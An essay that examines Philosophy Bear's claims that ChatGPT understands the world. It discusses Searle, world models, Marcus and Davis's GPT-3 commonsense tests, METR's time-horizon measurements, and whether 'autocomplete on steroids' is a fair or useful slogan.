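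Philosophy Bear thought the most important objection came from a commenter called TheAncientGreek. People play games in which they answer questions as historical figures, and nobody thinks a player briefly becomes Napoleon. Philosophy Bear replied that the player does create a "quasi-person", which differs from a real person only in degree. If we were much more intelligent and much better at simulating others, we would temporarily create someone psychologically similar to Napoleon, though not Napoleon himself.

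This reply assumes that a better simulation would be more separate from the person running it. But an actor playing Napoleon draws on their own memory, pride and fear, and a better performance might use the same mind more skilfully without creating a second one. The reply also depends on functionalism again, because if Searle is right about simulation, adding detail will never produce a person.

In the preface to *Republishing an old essay in light of current news on Bing's AI*, Philosophy Bear was inclined to agree that Sydney felt nothing, but thought the issue was "a bit more complex" than Sydney's critics allowed.

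More recent philosophy supports the claim about world models better than the one about persons. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions philosophers have proposed for mental representation. One is the structural match that Philosophy Bear relies on. The others are that internal states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, and arise through selection. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They are considering the chatbot's own beliefs and desires, and the case that a writer it simulates has them is weaker still.

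### What kind of understanding?

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he said a computer's understanding was "zero", not partial. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) think philosophers should stop asking for a yes-or-no answer, and distinguish three kinds of understanding.

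Conceptual understanding means connecting the different ways a thing can appear. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded both to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in various languages. When they amplified the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in every conversation, even naming it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

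State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track as the facts change. Principled understanding means finding a rule that explains many facts at once. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for this includes "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly does well on new examples, while its internal complexity falls. This suggests that it has replaced memorised answers with something simpler and more general. Even so, Beckmann and Queloz think that language models' understanding is radically different from ours.

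Philosophy Bear's argument can support the claim that language models have conceptual and state-of-the-world understanding, since both consist largely in having internal relations that match relations in the world. It doesn't establish that they have principled understanding, since one of the orbit networks predicted orbits well without finding Newton's law.

Millière and Buckner make a similar distinction between world models. The Othello network seems to have one in their minimal sense, which requires only an internal structure that matches what it models and guides what the system does. A more demanding definition requires the system to use its model to try out possible futures and work out what would have happened otherwise, and there is no evidence that the Othello network plays out future moves. Philosophy Bear's premise requires the ability to solve difficult problems, which some systems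 might manage with only the minimal kind. But people usually expect somebody who understands an engine to be able to say what would happen if a part failed.

Millière and Buckner also point out that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong, which is a problem for an argument based on text prediction alone. Training can reward a network for predicting the word "flat" in posts on a flat-Earth forum, even though the Earth is not flat. They report an argument, which Millière helped to develop, that training on human preferences can supply the missing standard of correctness because it favours factually accurate answers. If that is right, ChatGPT has a better claim to understand the world than the pure text predictor in Philosophy Bear's argument, even if neither has ever seen the things it writes about.

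## What do the tests show, and is "autocomplete" a fair description?

Philosophy Bear's first reason for thinking that ChatGPT understands the world is that it behaves as if it does, but their essays include very few tests of this. The essays mostly cite other people's results, such as those on Winograd schemas. The main exception is at the end of *ChatGPT understands language*, where Philosophy Bear asks the model about itself.

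Philosophy Bear told ChatGPT that they were a philosopher and explained the common view that an agent must connect words with experiences to understand them. They said ChatGPT threatened this view because it had learned only from text and yet could answer questions about the world, and asked whether it wanted to add anything to the debate. ChatGPT replied that it had no experiences or consciousness, but that its ability to give coherent answers could be seen as "a form of understanding in its own right". Philosophy Bear mentions no other attempts and ends the essay there, without drawing a conclusion from the reply.

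ChatGPT's reply is weak evidence that it comprehends the world. The prompt had suggested that it does, and a network could assemble this answer from familiar phrases, because people have written so much about whether computers understand language. Training on human ratings also affects how a chatbot describes itself. Philosophy Bear gives no reason to think that ChatGPT can observe its own workings, so a denial would have been equally weak evidence. Questions about flour, frogs or doorways are more useful, because a reader can check the answers.

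### Marcus and Davis test GPT-3

Marcus and Davis asked questions of this kind in August 2020. They wrote short passages for GPT-3 to continue. Most of the passages required some everyday knowledge. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so another researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He ran nearly every passage twice, once with the model always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness in the choice.

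In one passage, you have a bad cold, absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, and drink it. GPT-3 continued the passage with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half and remove the top.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, reported almost equal numbers of successes and failures, but called the totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the test passages to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded the ones it handled well and kept no record of them. The results therefore show what kinds of mistake GPT-3 made, but not how often it would make them on ordinary questions.

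In 2022 Scott Alexander retried six of the failed passages on a newer version of GPT-3 and judged four of the answers correct. In response, Davis and Marcus reran almost the whole set for *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

| | Runs | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

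A rise of 5 percentage points in samples this small could easily be chance. The runs weren't independent, but even if they had been, the figures would be consistent with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18.

Davis and Marcus also acknowledged some improvement that the tally doesn't show. The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers, and its mistakes were subtler. It now said that the cranberry and grape juice wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, an answer they marked as flawed. They graded strictly. When a restaurant forgot to bring a spoon for the soup, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, or for a fork or straw if there were no spoons, and they marked this as a failure because of the fork.

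Alexander's method had the opposite bias. Because he retested only failures, he could find improvement but not deterioration, although performance did sometimes get worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Chance also affects the output, so some failures would have turned into successes on a second try even if the model had not changed.

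### What right and wrong answers prove

A wrong answer shows that nobody should rely on the model for that question, but not that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In one of the 2020 passages, your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo when you were born. GPT-3's answer for your birthplace was Barcelona when it chose the most probable tokens, and Tokyo when its choice of tokens was partly random. The network was the same both times. It may have learned that babies are born where their mothers are but not always used that information, or it may have been guessing between the two cities. To find out, a tester would need many versions of the passage, with different cities and with the parents in either order.

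Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would conclude from these mistakes that the child had no model of the world, although the child and GPT-3 may have gone wrong for different reasons.

A later model's right answer refutes any claim that the question was beyond this kind of system, but it doesn't show how the model found the answer. Marcus and Davis had put their questions online, with notes explaining the faults in many of the bad answers, and OpenAI kept its training data secret. Marcus suggested that the developers might have added the examples to the training set, which could let a model pass the old test without being any better at new problems. This probably hadn't happened on a large scale by June 2022, since GPT-3 still failed 40% of the questions, but the worry grows as developers train on more of the internet.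 Testers can avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private.

Marcus replied more generally that better scores amounted to "zero qualitative change", because the models still lacked a model of the world. That year people had discovered that GPT-3 did better on some problems if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis got a wrong answer with this prompt on his first try, by asking when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, on the reasoning that a new cow takes that long to be born.

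Marcus offered to bet Alexander that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of such failures within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. The bet could not have distinguished between their views, since systems with a patchy model of the world and systems with none would both fail somewhere. Alexander made a more informative forecast, giving a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems.

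In 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed Marcus's lists. In January 2020 Marcus had published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and had called for investment in different approaches. GPT-3 later solved most of those problems. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 solved most of them. In early 2025 he asked ChatGPT for tables of facts about US states and Canadian provinces and again found mistakes. Todd pointed out that Marcus had used the free model, GPT-4o, and gave similar questions to o1, a paid model trained to work through problems step by step. GPT-4o had left out several states, while o1 listed all 50. Todd's questions differed slightly, because he asked o1 to count the vowels in the names of US states instead of Canadian provinces, and he thought the tables probably still contained some errors.

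This record is strong evidence against using such lists to predict what larger models will be unable to do. It is weaker evidence against Marcus's claim about understanding, since he never said that a model without understanding must fail any particular question. His bet was also about a model with "basically the same architecture but with more data", whereas o1 had a great deal of extra reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show that more text alone would have been enough.

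### "Autocomplete on steroids"

That extra training is also the first thing Philosophy Bear mentions in "You're not going to stop AI by pretending to be unimpressed by it". *bear discovers fire* quotes the essay's four complaints about the phrase "autocomplete on steroids" and answers each.

Philosophy Bear says "autocomplete" is a misleading description of a model that has been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A phone's autocomplete suggests the word its owner will probably type next, whereas a chatbot trained this way favours words that lead to highly rated answers. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) calls next-word prediction a "slightly mistaken" description of how language models behave and draws a comparison with chess, where a program can learn from labelled positions to predict who will win, but a player needs to learn which move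 to make.

The critic replied that autocomplete learns from feedback too, then conceded the point. The critic was right to concede, because a phone uses corrections to get better at predicting what its owner will type. "Autocomplete" has since become a less accurate description, as developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in coding and mathematics, where a program can check them. The word still describes how a model produces text, one token at a time, but not what training has optimised the text to do. This is also slightly awkward for Philosophy Bear, because the further training moves from predicting text, the less we can infer from a model's abilities about how much prediction alone can teach.

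Philosophy Bear also says the phrase gives people "false confidence" that they know what happens inside the model. The critic answered that they had no such confidence, that most of the engineers admit they don't know either, and that a philosopher is unlikely to know better. This is a fair reply to anyone who insists that the model understands the world, and equally to anyone who insists that it only completes text. As *against llm reductionism* grants, language models are pattern matchers in a sense, since parts of the network detect patterns in the input that help determine the output. But the same is true of the network that kept track of an Othello board.

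The critic also replies that language is a poor and "deeply contested" map of the world. How much this matters depends on the subject. Writers hardly disagree about whether copper conducts electricity, but they do disagree about whether speech can be violence. A network can't learn who is right about that from any amount of text, because the dispute is partly about how to use the word "violence". It could still learn how different people use the word, but that would be knowledge about those people.

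Philosophy Bear overstates the case by claiming that, past a certain point, predicting the next word requires at least a functional understanding of the world. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law shows that a predictor can predict a lot using a good summary.

### What prediction is good for

Philosophy Bear says the description "autocomplete" also leaves out the main discovery behind these models, which is that a text predictor can do useful things with very little preparation. If a document contains a question followed by the word "Answer", the likely continuation is an answer, so a good predictor can answer questions although nobody programmed it to. The critic didn't dispute this but asked what it was good for. They had been asking enthusiasts on LinkedIn to name one job that the technology would replace, and had never received a reply.

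Much better evidence about usefulness is now available. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original graph showed time horizons doubling every four months, and that an update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Someone who had only heard the models described as "autocomplete" would probably not expect these results.

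A model with a ten-hour time horizon would still fail half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The tasks are also self-contained and precisely described, unlike most work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to the measure, recommends treating the human times as those of a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who already knew the project would often be faster.

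Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The critic had teased Philosophy Bear by calling philosophy about as pure a "language-in-language-out game" as anyone could ask for. This evidence suggests that a job can be hard to automate even if it only involves turning text into text.

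### Who sets the exam, and will the curve flatten?

Philosophy Bear cited rising test scores and asked, "What numbers must I show you to make you take this seriously?" The critic replied that AI firms write the tests and also grade their own models on them. The critic also compared one popular benchmark to an IQ test, which they said measures only how good people are at IQ tests.

METR's work partly meets this objection, since it writes its own tasks and pays people to attempt them. But outsiders still depend on the firms for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish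 its broad conclusions and say where they relied on the removed evidence. That is far more than OpenAI allowed Marcus in 2020, but readers still have to trust some of the findings without seeing the evidence for them.

The critic's other objection to the scores was that the middle of an S-curve always looks exponential to somebody standing on it. Strictly, this is true of the early part. A standard S-curve has the formula

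*L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the midpoint and *k* sets the speed. Well before the midpoint, this is almost exactly the exponential *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part unchanged. So early data can't reveal how high the ceiling is, and Philosophy Bear can't infer from past growth that it will continue. Nor can the critic infer that it will soon stop.

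Progress had not stopped by late 2026. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), with most of the acceleration probably due to AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The left-wing magazine n+1 had claimed in autumn 2025 that progress was already slowing and would stall.

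Claims about how fast models are improving are less secure than claims about which model is better. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up or flattening. Measuring tasks by the hours they take helps, but going from one hour to two may not be as big a step as going from 13 to 26.

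### Whose job?

None of this identifies a job that AI will replace. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon take over a large share of office work, which goes well beyond completing well-described tasks. Most jobs also involve remembering earlier conversations, knowing how things are done, and deciding what is worth doing.

But requiring a model to do a whole job is too strict a test. If ten people using a language model can do the work of twelve, their employer may not replace the next two who leave, and no occupation will have disappeared. However, METR's results don't support the wording of Philosophy Bear's last complaint, which imagines "autocomplete on steroids" replacing everyone whose job can be done by receiving text and responding with text.

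The critic preferred a line from the writer Cory Doctorow, that AI can't do your job but its publicity may persuade your boss to fire you anyway. The worker is out of a job either way. Philosophy Bear similarly argued in October 2025 that AI would lead to job losses whether or not the investment in it was a bubble. But how workers should respond depends more on whether AI can do the work. Showing the employer its mistakes might save the job if it can't, but otherwise workers will need other arguments, about who owns it and who gets the money it saves.

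### Is it a useful slogan?

The critic ends by conceding that "autocomplete on steroids" may be "scientifically and philosophically inaccurate", but defends it as a concrete, everyday metaphor that can stir opposition among people who would find both essays unreadable. This is a claim about the slogan's political effect, which it might well have even if it is inaccurate.

The "autocomplete" description is popular. Transformer found that a social media post saying ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" and doesn't know things had more than 70,000 likes. The likes show that people enjoy the slogan, but not that anyone has joined a campaign or that a law has changed because of it.

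The critic's own reasoning suggests a weakness in the "autocomplete" slogan. They dislike criticism that dwells on the models' mistakes, because it accepts the terms set by the companies and people who build the models. Somebody who objects to a machine only because it works badly has no objection left once it works well. The slogan has the same problem, because most people will take "autocomplete" to mean that the machine isn't very capable. The critic also observed that the more people play with these systems, the more impressed they become, and compared the effect to the habit-forming design of smartphones. A commenter replied that if people who look closely at something are consistently impressed, it may actually be impressive. On either explanation, the slogan will be least convincing to the people who use the models most.

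Writers on the left have begun to complain that scepticism about what AI can do is harmful. Transformer argued that people who believe AI is a fake have nothing to do except expose it, and so leave regulating it or preparing for it to others. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, says this scepticism has "warped" otherwise hard-headed analysis on the left, while agreeing that there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take all the companies' claims at face value.

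Opponents of AI don't need the "autocomplete" slogan. Senator Bernie Sanders, perhaps the best-known figure on the American left, campaigns against the dangers of AI because he thinks it is powerful. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember who was running for Congress on a platform of AI regulation, told Transformer that constituents who approached him were worried about what AI could do, not dismissive of it. Such a candidate will tend to meet worried people, but they are the kind of people an opposition movement would want to recruit.
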